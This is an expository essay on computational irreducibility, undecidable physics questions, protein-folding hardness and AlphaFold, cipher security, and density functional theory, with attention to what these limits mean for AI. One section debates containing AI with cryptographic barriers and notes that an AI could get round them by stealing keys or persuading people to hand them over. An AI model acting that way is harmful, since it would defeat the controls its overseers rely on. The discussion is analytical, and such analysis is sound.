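Taken literally, computational irreducibility is too strict, because a precomputed table can reduce the number of steps for any elementary automaton. The state of a block of four cells after four steps depends only on the starting states of those cells and the four on either side. Once a computer has stored the result for each of the 2¹², or 4,096, possible patterns of these twelve cells, one lookup replaces 16 separate updates. A useful definition therefore has to rule out only speedups that grow with the length of the run. Israeli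 and Goldenfeld (2006), in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, note that Wolfram allows for "superficial reducibility" but never clearly distinguishes it from genuine reducibility.

| Claim | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Some exponential-time problems, such as perfect chess on growing boards, have no polynomial-time method | Proved |
| No algorithm answers every question about what Rule 110 eventually does | Proved |
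| Predicting Rule 110 is not in NC | True if NC is smaller than P, which nobody has proved |
| Rule 30, which produces random-looking patterns, allows no large shortcut | Conjecture |
| Most complex systems in nature allow no large shortcut | Conjecture |

Wolfram also tested whether neural networks could find shortcuts. He trained a network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of one automaton's behaviour, each 64 cells wide, and tested it on continuing new patterns. It was usually right where the behaviour was simple but only roughly right where it was complicated, and its errors grew as the pattern continued. A network he trained on the three-body problem did well on simple paths and worse on complicated ones.

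Wolfram treats the second failure as further evidence that the three-body problem is irreducible. This evidence is weak because a small network can miss a shortcut that exists. Neither test shows a limit on what an AI could predict, because, as he says, an AI that ran the automaton's rule would get everything right. Current AI systems can write and run such a program in seconds.

Wolfram also argues that every irreducible system has infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, aspects that are easy to predict, and that science has mostly studied these. He expects neural networks to find some that people have missed, particularly in data unlike anything human senses take in. His "no" therefore rules out AI working out everything, but leaves open how many of the questions scientists care about lie in such pockets.

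### From steps to experiments

Even where no shortcut exists, a simulation can be faster than an experiment, because a computer may calculate each step in less time than the step takes in nature. Laskar and Gastineau's simulations covered five billion years of planetary motion in six months, ten billion times faster than the planets move. They used no shortcut, but the computer calculated each half-day of motion in far less than half a day.

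A drop of water is the opposite case. It contains more than 10²¹ molecules. A computer that updated a billion billion molecules a second would need about half an hour to update each of them once, and one update typically covers about a millionth of a billionth of a second of their motion. The experiment is enormously faster than a simulation of every molecule, but this is because of the number of molecules, not irreducibility. Engineers avoid the problem by describing the water with a few quantities such as pressure and velocity.

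Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested how often this kind of coarse-graining works for automata. They grouped the cells of an automaton A into blocks of N and used a fixed table P to replace each block with a single cell. They then looked for another automaton B such that

P(A run for N steps) = B run for one step on P(A's starting row)

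If B exists, anyone who needs only the block values can run B instead of A. Rule 146, for example, produces random-looking patterns. Under this rule, three adjacent 1s can arise only from five adjacent 1s, and so only from nine adjacent 1s three steps earlier. Suppose P gives 1 for the block 111 and 0 for every other block. Then a block has the value 1 only if it and both its neighbours did three steps before. This is Rule 128, under which patches of 1s shrink from the edges.

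Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-grained version for 240 of the 256 elementary automata. The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their equivalents under swapping left with right or 0 with 1. The coarse versions vary greatly in usefulness, and many of the 240 automata were simple to begin with. One coarse version of Rule 110 records only whether a block is 01010, but no block is after the first step because the rule never produces that pattern. Other versions of Rule 110 kept more information but were not much simpler than the original. With blocks of eleven cells, the 2,048 possible block states were reduced by only 463.

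Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended the search for links between elementary automata from blocks of four cells to blocks of seven. Trying every table for seven-cell blocks would have taken about 10²⁷ years, but their method discards bad tables early and ran on a laptop. It found 56 new links, none of them at size seven, and Song and Grochow don't know how to prove that no others remain. In their 2006 paper, Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that almost every automaton has a coarse version at a large enough scale, but a version at a very large scale may be as uninformative as the one that looks for 01010.

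Universality, then, does not determine whether a particular coarse question about an automaton is easy to answer. In Israeli and Goldenfeld's example, each cell holds a letter that follows Rule 110 and a digit that follows Rule 128. The whole system is as hard to predict as Rule 110, but the digits alone are easy to predict.

### Physical questions with no algorithm

Some physical models can also imitate a computer, which makes certain questions about them undecidable. In 1990 Cristopher Moore described one in which a single particle moves smoothly through three-dimensional space. His method stores a computer's memory in the digits of the particle's position. Suppose the binary digits of the coordinate x hold the memory to the right of the point where the computer is reading, and those of y hold the memory to the left. If x = 0.1011 and y = 0.01, moving one place to the right shifts the first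 digit of x to the front of y, giving x = 0.011 and y = 0.101.

This doubles x and drops the whole-number part, as in the doubling map, and squeezes y by half. Chaotic motion stretches and squeezes in the same way, so a suitable force can make the particle carry out a program. Whether the particle ever reaches a certain region then depends on whether the program stops, and no algorithm can decide that for every program, even if the observer knows the starting position exactly.

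The construction needs infinitely many exact digits. On a table one metre across, the quantum limit allows a pinball's position to be specified to only about 56 binary digits in each direction. A computer with so little memory must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so whether it ever stops is decidable.

In theory, fluids can compute too. In 2021 Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas constructed a steady three-dimensional flow in which the path of a speck of fluid can simulate any computer. Their fluid has no viscosity and fills a curved space whose geometry they designed for the purpose. As with Moore's particle, the simulation works only if the speck's position is exact.

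The best-known undecidable question in physics is whether a material has a spectral gap, an energy difference between its lowest-energy state and the next one up. The gap strongly affects how the material behaves near absolute zero. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (2015) proved that no algorithm can use the interactions between neighbouring particles to decide, for every material of a general kind, whether it has a gap. Later work extended the result to chains of particles.

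Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, explain how the proof for chains works. The interactions make the lowest-energy state encode the full history of a computation, and the energy of that state changes if the computation stops. The change is tiny for a long computation, so the proof divides the chain into segments separated by markers and runs a copy of the program in each. If the program stops, the lowest-energy state has many segments just long enough for it to finish, and their small energy changes add up. If it never stops, a single segment fills the whole chain. The proof then uses this difference to make a material that has no gap if the program stops and has a gap if it never does.

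This arrangement depends on an energy bonus for each segment, which is at most 2^(−2^w) for a segment of w sites, or below 10⁻¹⁹ for six sites. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia prove that adding an energy penalty to each marker, however small, makes the question decidable for this family of chains. Above a certain length the penalty outweighs the bonus, so a computer has to check only chains up to a fixed length. Their result covers one disturbance, and the original designers argued that the question would stay undecidable under small changes to some other terms.

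Despite undecidability, an algorithm can still produce upper bounds that get ever closer to the true gap of an infinite chain, but no general algorithm can produce lower bounds that do so, according to *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (2026). A computer could therefore eventually confirm that a gap is smaller than some value, but no general algorithm could confirm that a gap exists.

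These theorems rule out only a single method that works for every infinite material with exactly specified interactions. An experiment wouldn't answer the undecidable question either, because a laboratory sample is finite and an instrument cannot distinguish a small enough gap from none. For a finite sample, the gap is computable in principle, but the size of the calculation is the obstacle.

### What noise does to the impossibility results

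In the earlier cases, statistics could still be predicted when individual outcomes could not, but in some idealised systems the statistics are unpredictable too. *How to lose at Monte Carlo* (2019) describes a simple system without noise whose typical long-run statistics no algorithm can compute. *Ulam meets Turing* (2025) constructs such systems among the quadratic maps, the family that includes the logistic map.

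Random noise can remove this obstacle. In *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012) consider systems whose state is a finite list of numbers, each confined to a limited range, and add a small random disturbance after every step. They prove that for almost every noise level, an algorithm can compute the system's long-run statistics, even if no algorithm could do so without the noise.

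Noise helps because, as in Reif and Tate's particle computer, digits below the noise level can no longer store a program. For a system with one variable and noise of about 1%, a computer could divide the range into a few hundred cells, calculate the chance of moving from each cell to every other, and work out how often the system visits each cell. Braverman and colleagues show that the time needed grows polynomially with the accuracy required if the system settles into only one long-run pattern. With bell-curve noise and a further technical condition, computing digits finer than the noise takes polynomial time in the number of digits.

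These results have a weakness, because their time limits hide factors that depend on the system. As with the grid for the planets, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each variable were divided into 100 parts, GraphCast's description of the atmosphere would need 100^(5.4 million) cells, so climate scientists have to sample many runs instead.

Braverman and colleagues conjecture that noise removes this kind of impossibility from every system with a fixed number of variables. They point out that an ordinary computer resists noise very well but would need unlimited memory to run every possible program. They also suggest that how hard a noisy system is to predict depends on how many bits it can store reliably. A system that stores M bits has about 2^M distinguishable states, and in the worst case a predictor may have to follow it through a large share of them.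 M is about 56 for each coordinate of the pinball's position at its quantum limit, and in the billions for a laptop.

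## Protein folding, encryption and worst-case hardness

A proof that a problem is hard in the worst case does not establish how hard it is for typical inputs. In 1998 computer scientists proved that a simplified form of protein folding is NP-complete, yet by 2020 a neural network could predict the shapes of most single proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. There is no such proof for breaking a modern cipher without its key, but no publicly known attack comes close to breaking the standard ciphers.

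### Levinthal's count

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 kinds, that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does. Myoglobin, for example, stores oxygen in muscle because it has a pocket that holds an iron-containing molecule (Understanding AI, *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*). Biologists usually measure a protein's shape by growing a crystal of it and recording how the crystal scatters X-rays. This is expensive, so they have long wanted to calculate the shape from its amino acid sequence.

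In *How to Fold Graciously* (1969), Cyrus Levinthal estimated how many shapes a calculation of a protein's folded structure might have to consider. A chain of 150 amino acids can rotate at about 300 places, not counting its side chains. Levinthal put the number of possible shapes at 10³⁰⁰, which corresponds to ten settings for each rotation. A real protein folds within seconds, and he estimated that it could try at most about 10⁸ shapes in that time. Karplus (1997) estimates that a chain of 100 amino acids would need about 10⁵² years to try 10⁷⁰ shapes at 10⁻¹¹ seconds each.

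Levinthal concluded that proteins don't search at random. He thought short stretches of the chain quickly form stable arrangements, which then guide the rest. *Levinthal's paradox* (Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi, 1992) used a simple model to show that a small energy penalty for wrong local arrangements is enough to shorten the search to a realistic time.

A toy calculation shows why such a small penalty matters. Suppose a chain has 100 links, each with one right setting and two wrong ones. If all settings are equally likely, the whole chain is right with probability 3⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸. Now suppose each wrong setting has 4kT more energy than the right one, where kT is the typical energy of random thermal motion. A wrong setting is then e⁻⁴, or 0.018, times as likely as the right one. Each link is right 1/(1 + 2 × 0.018), or 96.5%, of the time, and the whole chain is right about 3% of the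 time.

Even a guided search can be slow for long chains. *A Firefly-Inspired Method for Protein Structure Prediction in Lattice Models* cites an estimate by Finkelstein and Badretdinov that the worst-case folding time for n amino acids is roughly e^(n^(2/3)) nanoseconds. For 100 amino acids that is about two seconds, to within a factor of about 100, and for 1,000 it is far longer than the age of the universe. Large proteins avoid the problem because they mostly fold in separate parts, called domains.

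### What the lattice proofs cover

A huge number of possible answers doesn't prove that a problem is hard. A road map has an enormous number of routes between two towns, but a navigation program finds the shortest one quickly. *Computational Complexity of a Problem in Molecular-Structure Prediction* pointed out that, without a proper analysis, nobody could rule out a method for predicting a protein's shape that was much more selective than trying every shape. Complexity theory offered a way to determine whether such a method could exist.

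The best-known proofs use the hydrophobic-polar model, which Ken Dill introduced in 1985. It reduces the 20 amino acids to two kinds, H (which avoids water) and P (which does not), and places the chain on a grid, with one amino acid per site. A fold scores one point for each pair of H's that are adjacent on the grid but not along the chain. On a square grid, for example, the chain HPPH scores one point if it bends into a U and none if it lies straight. A higher score represents lower energy, so the best fold is the one with the most points.

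The yes-or-no version of this problem is whether a given chain has a fold that scores at least k points. It is in NP because a computer can quickly check a proposed fold by counting its contacts. Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues (1998) proved in *On the Complexity of Protein Folding* that it is NP-complete in two dimensions. They started from the Hamilton cycle problem, which is to decide whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once, and translated each network into a chain of H and P. Kjos-Hanssen (2025) notes in *Concatenative nonmonotonicity and optimal links in HP protein folding models* that the three-dimensional version is also NP-complete.

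So unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method finds the best score for every chain in this model. The theorem leaves open whether a method could get close to the best score, and whether the chains in living things are among the hard ones. It also assumes that the right answer is the fold with the lowest energy, which Levinthal had doubted. He thought a protein needs only a shape stable enough to survive, and that if this is also the lowest-energy shape, evolution is the reason.

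### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape

AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's structure without searching for the lowest energy. It first searches databases for related sequences from other organisms and lines them up so that matching positions form columns. Some columns change together. Suppose that position 20 has a positive charge and position 85 a negative one in most species, while in others both charges are reversed. Contact between the two positions in the folded protein would explain this, because a mutation at one would have broken the attraction until a second mutation at the other restored it. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* traces recent progress in structure prediction to statistical methods that used such patterns to predict which positions touch.

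AlphaFold 2's neural network combines the aligned sequences with a table that has an entry for every pair of amino acids. A chain of 150 amino acids has 11,175 pairs, which is far more manageable than 10³⁰⁰. The network repeatedly updates the table from the sequences and the sequences from the table. It also compares pairs that share an amino acid, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. The last part of the network places every atom in space and estimates how accurate each part of the result is. The network then takes its output as input and refines it over a few more rounds.

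Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on measured protein shapes from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that experimenters have been filling since the 1970s. AlphaFold 2 also uses the evolutionary record of which changes a protein tolerates. The lattice theorem includes neither kind of evidence.

AlphaFold 2 became famous at CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest held every two years. Contestants receive the sequences of proteins and predict their shapes, which experimenters have measured but not yet published. The main score, GDT_TS, is the average of the percentages of amino acids placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom.) If those percentages are 75, 90, 98 and 100, the score is about 91. AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 on most single proteins, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*.

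### Why the theorem did not bind

| | Lattice theorem | Structure prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sequences | Every possible chain | Mostly proteins that evolution has kept |
| Length | Grows without limit | Usually a few hundred amino acids |
| Answer | The exact best score | A shape accurate to about an atom's width |
| Information | The chain and the scoring rule | Also related sequences and measured shapes |

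A protein that had to solve a hard instance of the folding problem to fold would probably get stuck, because nobody expects molecules to solve NP-complete problems quickly, any more than computers. Such a protein would be of little use to a cell, so evolution has tended to keep sequences that fold easily. In his talk, Levinthal asked whether a random chain of 150 amino acids would need to have a unique fold, and answered "Probably not." The hardness theorem still holds, and AlphaFold 2 isn't a counterexample, because it doesn't find exact energy minima for arbitrary chains.

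AlphaFold 2 has saved biologists a great many measurements, but only because others had already made well over 100,000 of them. Levinthal suggested in 1969 that enough X-ray data might reveal which local interactions matter most. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, note that AlphaFold can predict a small fraction of natural proteins accurately without any related sequences, so it seems to have learned some general rules of folding, though it learned those from measured structures too.

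*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) later tested coding agents, AI systems that write and run their own programs, on predicting protein structures within a fixed time and without a specialised network. According to a summary of the results, the agents did reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures, and much worse without them. They were also barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts. So far, general ability has not been a good substitute for the data.

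### Where prediction stands

Structure predictions for single proteins have little room left to improve. In CASP16, held in 2024, the best predictions were hardly better than two years earlier. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, attribute this to the limited accuracy of the experiments. Yuan and colleagues found no protein whose overall fold the entrants as a whole got wrong. In three cases, the predictions helped suggest improvements to the measured structures.

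The remaining failures often occur when the sequence alone doesn't determine the shape. Yuan and colleagues describe a fragment of a bird virus protein that experimenters had cut from a longer chain. In the measured structure, one end folds back and joins a sheet, but most models predicted the straight helix that the end would probably form in the complete protein. Models also missed loops that change shape when the protein binds to a partner.

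Results for groups of molecules are more mixed. The share of multi-protein complexes with at least one successful prediction rose from 31% in 2020 to 90% in 2022, when entrants could use a version of AlphaFold trained on complexes. Antibodies attached to their targets are harder to predict, probably because the two have not evolved together. Predictions were still poor for three of the eight such complexes in CASP16. RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, is harder still. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found almost all predictions inaccurate when no similar structure was available, and suspect the main reason is a lack of training data. Experimenters released only 116 structures of RNA alone in 2024.

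Many proteins also switch between several shapes. CASP16 included ten targets with more than one distinct shape, and entrants accurately predicted a previously unknown shape for only one of them. AlphaFold 3, the 2024 successor, predicted the position of small drug-like molecules in the protein to within about one ångström in roughly half of the cases. Predictions of how tightly the molecules bind were much worse, with a Kendall's τ of 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means they put two molecules in the right order about 71% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Giving the entrants the measured structures didn't help, so even a perfect structure seems to leave much of a drug's behaviour unknown.

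In 2026, Inc. Russia reported that five drug companies had jointly trained OpenFold3, an open counterpart of AlphaFold 3, on 20,167 unpublished structures of proteins with small molecules attached. The structures never left the companies' computers, which exchanged only updates to the model's parameters. On 1,056 test structures, the share of highly accurate predictions rose from about a third to more than half. The result hasn't been peer reviewed, but it is what one would expect if missing measurements are the main obstacle to accurate prediction.

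The other development relies on sequences, which are much cheaper to collect than structures. In May, Biohub (2026), a non-profit research organisation, released ESMFold2, which builds on a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. Biohub says researchers used it to design proteins that bind to five targets in cancer and immunology, and that laboratory tests confirmed the binding. The designs had little in common with sequences in public databases, so the model was probably not copying known binders. The computer search took days, but the team still had to make and test the proteins.

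The next contest, CASP17, ended in Rome in November 2026. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. The team ran several prediction programs and selected the best of the resulting structures. Its rankings don't show how closely the predictions matched experimental structures.

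### Ciphers need hardness on average

A cipher scrambles a message using a secret key, which is a string of binary digits. A 128-digit key has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values. A computer that tried 10¹⁸ keys a second would need 3.4 × 10²⁰ seconds to try them all, which is about 10¹³ years, or 800 times the age of the universe. A computer a thousand times faster would still need about ten billion years.

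Like Levinthal's count, this is only the work required by the slowest method. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys, yet people solve such ciphers in newspaper puzzles by looking for patterns instead of trying keys. The most common symbol, for example, probably stands for E. A secure cipher must have many keys and also leave no such patterns to exploit.

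A cipher must be hard to break for nearly every key, which is a stronger requirement than worst-case hardness. If it were very hard to break for one key in a million and easy for the rest, it would be useless, even though its worst case was hard. Designers therefore need problems that are hard on average over randomly chosen keys.

Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman's 1978 cipher shows how an NP-complete problem can fail this test. The cipher uses the problem of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. The receiver starts with an easy list, in which each number is larger than the sum of those before it, such as 2, 3, 7, 14, 30. To disguise it, the receiver multiplies each number by 17 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 61, which gives the public list 34, 51, 58, 55, 22. A sender encrypts the message 10110 by adding the first, third and fourth public numbers, for a total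 of 147. The receiver multiplies 147 by 18, which undoes the multiplication by 17, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 61, which is 23. On the easy list, only 2, 7 and 14 add up to 23, so the receiver recovers the message.

An eavesdropper has to recover the message from only the public list and the total, a problem that is NP-complete for arbitrary lists. But the cipher's public lists were disguised easy lists, and in 1982 Adi Shamir found a fast method that works back from almost any such list to an easy one. His attack didn't contradict the NP-completeness theorem, because the cipher didn't use the lists that make the general problem hard.

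Nobody has proved that the ciphers in everyday use are hard to break. A proof for a family of ciphers with ever longer keys would also prove that P differs from NP, because checking a guessed key is quick. But P could differ from NP even if every practical cipher had a fast attack. Confidence in these ciphers comes mainly from decades of failed attempts to break them.

The one-time pad is an exception. It encrypts each message with a new random key as long as the message. Every message of that length matches the encrypted text under some key, so an eavesdropper lacks the information to identify the right one, even with unlimited computing power. People rarely use this method because delivering such long keys in secret is about as difficult as delivering the messages in secret.

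### Quantum computers and ways round the cipher

A large enough quantum computer would greatly reduce some of these estimates. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum method for factoring large numbers into primes in polynomial time. It would break RSA, a widely used encryption system that relies on factoring being hard. Lov Grover published the best general quantum method for searching keys in 1996. It needs only about the square root of the usual number of trials, so a 128-bit key takes about 2⁶⁴ steps. At a million steps a second, one machine would still need about 600,000 years. Sharing the work among a million machines would make the search only a thousand times faster, and a 256-bit key brings the number of steps back up to 2¹²⁸.

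Cryptographers have responded to Shor's method by moving to other problems, many of them about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. For some lattice problems, theorists have proved that solving random instances is at least as hard as solving the worst instances of a related problem. Merkle and Hellman's cipher had no such proof, and the instances it used turned out to be easy to solve. But theorists have only conjectured that the related lattice problem is hard.

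Even a complete proof of security would cover only the attacks it models. Suppose a program checks an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake. There are 26⁸, or about 200 billion, possible passwords, but an attacker who can time each check can find the letters one by one in at most 26 × 8, or 208, guesses. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern lists methods the US National Security Agency has used, such as tampering with computers in the post, stealing keys and planting weaknesses in security software. Gwern concludes that the exact difficulty of factoring is among the least important influences on a system's security.

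### Whether hard problems confine an AI

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory in 2013, draws a much broader conclusion from cryptography. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams (2026) argues that debates about superintelligence rely on the word "intelligence", which has no technical definition, whereas computer scientists can define hardness exactly. He proposes that people who want to contain AI build barriers out of hard problems, as cryptographers do. Even without such barriers, he expects hard problems to be so common in nature that any AI will be "boxed in" much as people are. He admits that nobody has proved that P differs from NP, and that he has no exact way to apply cryptography to AI safety.

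His first proposal has some merit. An AI without the right key probably can't forge a digital signature or read a well-encrypted file, however intelligent it is, and engineers can design systems that rely on this. The AI could still steal the key or persuade someone to hand it over. *10 quick takes about AGI* likewise expects some ciphers to withstand even a superintelligence, but doubts that this would matter much to one that could take the computer apart.

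The claim about natural problems is weaker, and Adams's own examples count against it. One is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities and is NP-hard. Gwern notes that programs have solved it exactly for as many as 85,900 cities. For a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, programs have found a route within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length, a difference that would hardly matter to a delivery company.

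Gwern was answering the writer Ramez Naam, who had listed some forms of protein folding among the exponentially hard problems that he thought made a sudden leap in AI unlikely. Gwern replied that such arguments work only if several doubtful steps all hold. Typical instances may be much easier than the worst ones, and an approximate answer may be good enough. Complexity classes also ignore constant factors, so two agents facing the same exponential growth can differ a thousandfold in speed. An agent can also change the problem, as when a warehouse robot with poor vision follows barcodes stuck to the floor.

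Small advantages can also add up. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen, whose peak chess rating was 2882, with a 2016 program rated 3358. The standard formula gives the program an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94

per game. If it wins each game with that probability and there are no draws, it wins a five-game match 99.8% of the time. The exponential cost of perfect chess on large boards does nothing to protect Carlsen.

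In a LessWrong discussion of Gwern's essay, several readers accepted its conclusion but thought the essay went too far in dismissing complexity theory. One argued that a problem's complexity class is good evidence of how hard it will be in practice, especially for average cases and approximate answers. Another added that problems in harder classes tend to have larger constant factors. A third gave the example of exact inference in a large probabilistic network, where no realistic increase in computing power would make the obvious method practical. The person who started the discussion claimed that a complexity class is almost no evidence about what an AI could do, but later withdrew the strong form of that claim.

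In 1998 the lattice proofs were a good reason to stop looking for a fast program that finds the exact best fold of every chain, and nobody has found one since. But they were weak evidence that biologists would never be able to predict a protein's shape. Hardness results are a better guide to ciphers, because designers choose the instances to be hard and an approximate key is usually useless.

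## Electrons in materials and the limits of approximation

The Schrödinger equation, published in 1926, governs how electrons behave, which determines most of a material's properties, from colour to strength. No computer can solve the equation exactly for more than a few electrons, so materials scientists use approximations. How many experiments calculation could replace depends on how accurate those approximations can get.

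In 2023 a computational physicist argued that a superintelligence would still need experiments to develop new technology. His or her example was calculating a material's band gap, the range of energies that its electrons cannot have. The gap determines the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell can absorb, and transistors depend on it too. In silicon it is about 1.1 electronvolts (eV). The physicist asked how long a computer would need to calculate the gap of an unfamiliar material to within 1%, given only its chemical makeup and crystal structure.

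### Storing the state of 28 electrons

A single electron has no definite position. Its quantum state, or wavefunction, assigns a number to every place where it might turn up. With ten grid points in each of three dimensions, that takes 10³ numbers. Electrons repel each other, so the state of two electrons needs a number for every pair of places, or 10⁶ in all. Each further electron multiplies the total by a thousand, so N electrons on K points per dimension need

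K^(3N) numbers

One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, together have 28 electrons, so storing their wavefunction takes 10⁸⁴ numbers. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Swapping two electrons changes only the wavefunction's sign, so most of these numbers are redundant, but about 10⁵⁴ remain, even ignoring spin. A computer with a thousand times more memory could handle just one more electron.

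### Density functional theory and GW

Density functional theory (DFT) works with the electron density, the average number of electrons at each place. On the same grid, the density takes only 1,000 numbers, however many electrons there are. In the 1960s Pierre Hohenberg, Walter Kohn and Lu Sham showed that the lowest energy the electrons can have, the ground-state energy, is

E = minimum over all densities ρ of { ∫ V(r) ρ(r) dr + F[ρ] }

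Here V is the pull of the atomic nuclei, which differs from one material to the next. F covers the electrons' motion and their repulsion, and is the same for every material. The formula is exact, but nobody has a practical way to compute F exactly. Kohn and Sham's method computes most of F by treating each electron as if it moved separately in an average field. The remainder is the exchange–correlation functional, which users have to approximate. The field and the density depend on each other, so the computer starts from a guess and recomputes each in turn until the density stops changing.

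The simplest approximation, LDA, gives each point the exchange–correlation energy of a uniform electron gas with the same density. Another method, GW, takes more computation. It calculates how the other electrons rearrange around one that enters or leaves the material, which is closer to what a band gap measures. Even with the exact functional, the gap between DFT's single-electron energies would not equal the true band gap, which has to be calculated by comparing the material's total energy with its energies after gaining and after losing one electron.

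The physicist illustrated how long these calculations take by assuming that a 128-core supercomputer needs one minute for an LDA calculation with 100 outer electrons (the inner ones hardly matter). The computing time grows as N³ for LDA and N⁴ for GW, where N is the number of electrons.

| Outer electrons | LDA | GW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 16 hours | about 2 years |
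| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

These times ignore constant factors, so they show how computing time grows with the number of electrons, not how long a real program would take. The growth is polynomial rather than exponential for both methods, but polynomial growth can also be prohibitive. A computer a thousand times faster could treat ten times as many electrons in the same time with LDA, but only 5.6 times as many with GW.

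The methods also fall well short of 1% accuracy. LDA often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two or more. A quick version of GW misses by 20% or more for some materials. Full GW is sometimes almost exactly right, but it is off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. The physicist concluded that no current method is guaranteed to come within 1% for every material, however long it runs. Approximate results are still useful for screening. A rough calculation can eliminate 90% of the candidates and a better one can narrow down the rest, so that researchers then make only the last few in a laboratory.

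### Whether an AI could find better approximations

The obvious reply is that a superintelligence would invent better methods. The physicist asked how anyone could be sure of that, since there is a mathematical limit to the accuracy possible in a given time and nobody knows where it lies. This is a fair challenge, but not knowing the limit also weakens the physicist's own conclusion. The error figures come from a comparison published in 2006, so they describe the methods of that time and don't set a lower bound on the error of future ones.

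Several commenters made versions of this point. One, a former experimentalist, asked whether physicists would still be using GW after another century of work, and suggested that a theorist who concentrated on diamond could do better, perhaps by including the interaction between electrons and vibrating atoms. Including it could remove most of the 8% error, because full GW tends to overestimate gaps and vibrations lower diamond's band gap by roughly 0.3 eV, or about 6%, even at absolute zero. Another commenter objected to the word "incomputable", because a problem that is intractable in general can have easy instances.

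Others pointed to AlphaFold's success with proteins. The physicist answered that problems in different fields need not be equally hard, and guessed that the alternatives to AlphaFold had been human rules of thumb, whereas physicists already had the exact equation for electrons. Both sides argued by analogy. Complexity theory and later work on learned models provide more direct evidence.

### What complexity theory proves about electrons

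The class QMA is the quantum counterpart of NP. It contains the problems for which a quantum computer can quickly check a proposed solution, which may itself be a quantum state. Most experts believe even quantum computers cannot solve the hardest of these problems quickly.

Schuch and Verstraete (2007) proved in *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory* that finding a ground-state energy is QMA-hard for the Hubbard model with a separately chosen magnetic field at each site. In this model, electrons hop between neighbouring sites of a grid and repel each other when two share a site. The proof starts from a grid of spins, which behave like tiny magnets, whose lowest energy is QMA-hard to find. Extra spins in strong fields relay interactions between their neighbours, and setting these fields can make a uniform grid reproduce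 any pattern of interactions. Electrons can then replace the spins if they repel each other so strongly that each site holds exactly one.

The same proof limits DFT. If a computer could evaluate F quickly, it could find the ground-state energy of any such grid by repeatedly adjusting the density to lower the energy, because the problem has no false minima. A fast method for F would therefore solve every problem in QMA, so computing F is QMA-hard. Unless QMA equals P, no approximation to the functional can be both fast and accurate enough for every system.

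"Accurate enough" here means an error that shrinks as the system grows. Schuch and Verstraete note that much lower accuracy usually suffices in practice, and that DFT works well despite their theorem. The site-by-site magnetic fields are artificial too. O'Gorman, Irani and colleagues removed them in *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete* (2021), but their proof instead encodes the computation in a special choice of orbitals, the functions that describe where each electron may be. *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (2013) warns that such worst-case results show that a limit exists but not how far away it is.

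Experiments would not help much with the hard cases either. A material whose ground state is hard to find even for a quantum computer would probably get stuck at a higher energy, as would a protein whose folding problem is hard. A scientist who wants to know how a real sample behaves may therefore never need the answer to the QMA-hard question.

### How hard ordinary molecules are

In *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) found no evidence that quantum computers have an exponential advantage in calculating ground-state energies across chemistry in general. People often expect such an advantage, which would imply that the computing resources ordinary computers need for chemistry grow exponentially with the size of the system.

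The standard quantum method needs a starting state that resembles the ground state. The number of repetitions grows as 1/S², where S² measures the resemblance. For clusters of iron and sulfur atoms, Lee and colleagues found that S² for the simplest starting states fell exponentially with the number of metal atoms, to about 10⁻⁷ for a cluster of eight, which means about ten million repetitions. A better starting state has to come from another method, usually run on an ordinary computer, and that method can often calculate the energy as well.

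The computation required by the best ordinary methods seems to grow polynomially on many realistic problems. For chain molecules of 20 to 120 carbon atoms, one highly accurate method took time nearly proportional to chain length, with a constant error per carbon atom. Lee and colleagues stress that this is not a proof, that particular molecules may be exceptions, and that polynomial growth can still make calculations impractical. They also studied only ground states. *Mind the gaps* (2025) describes the behaviour of electrons over time as a more plausible area for a quantum advantage, because ordinary methods handle it much less well.

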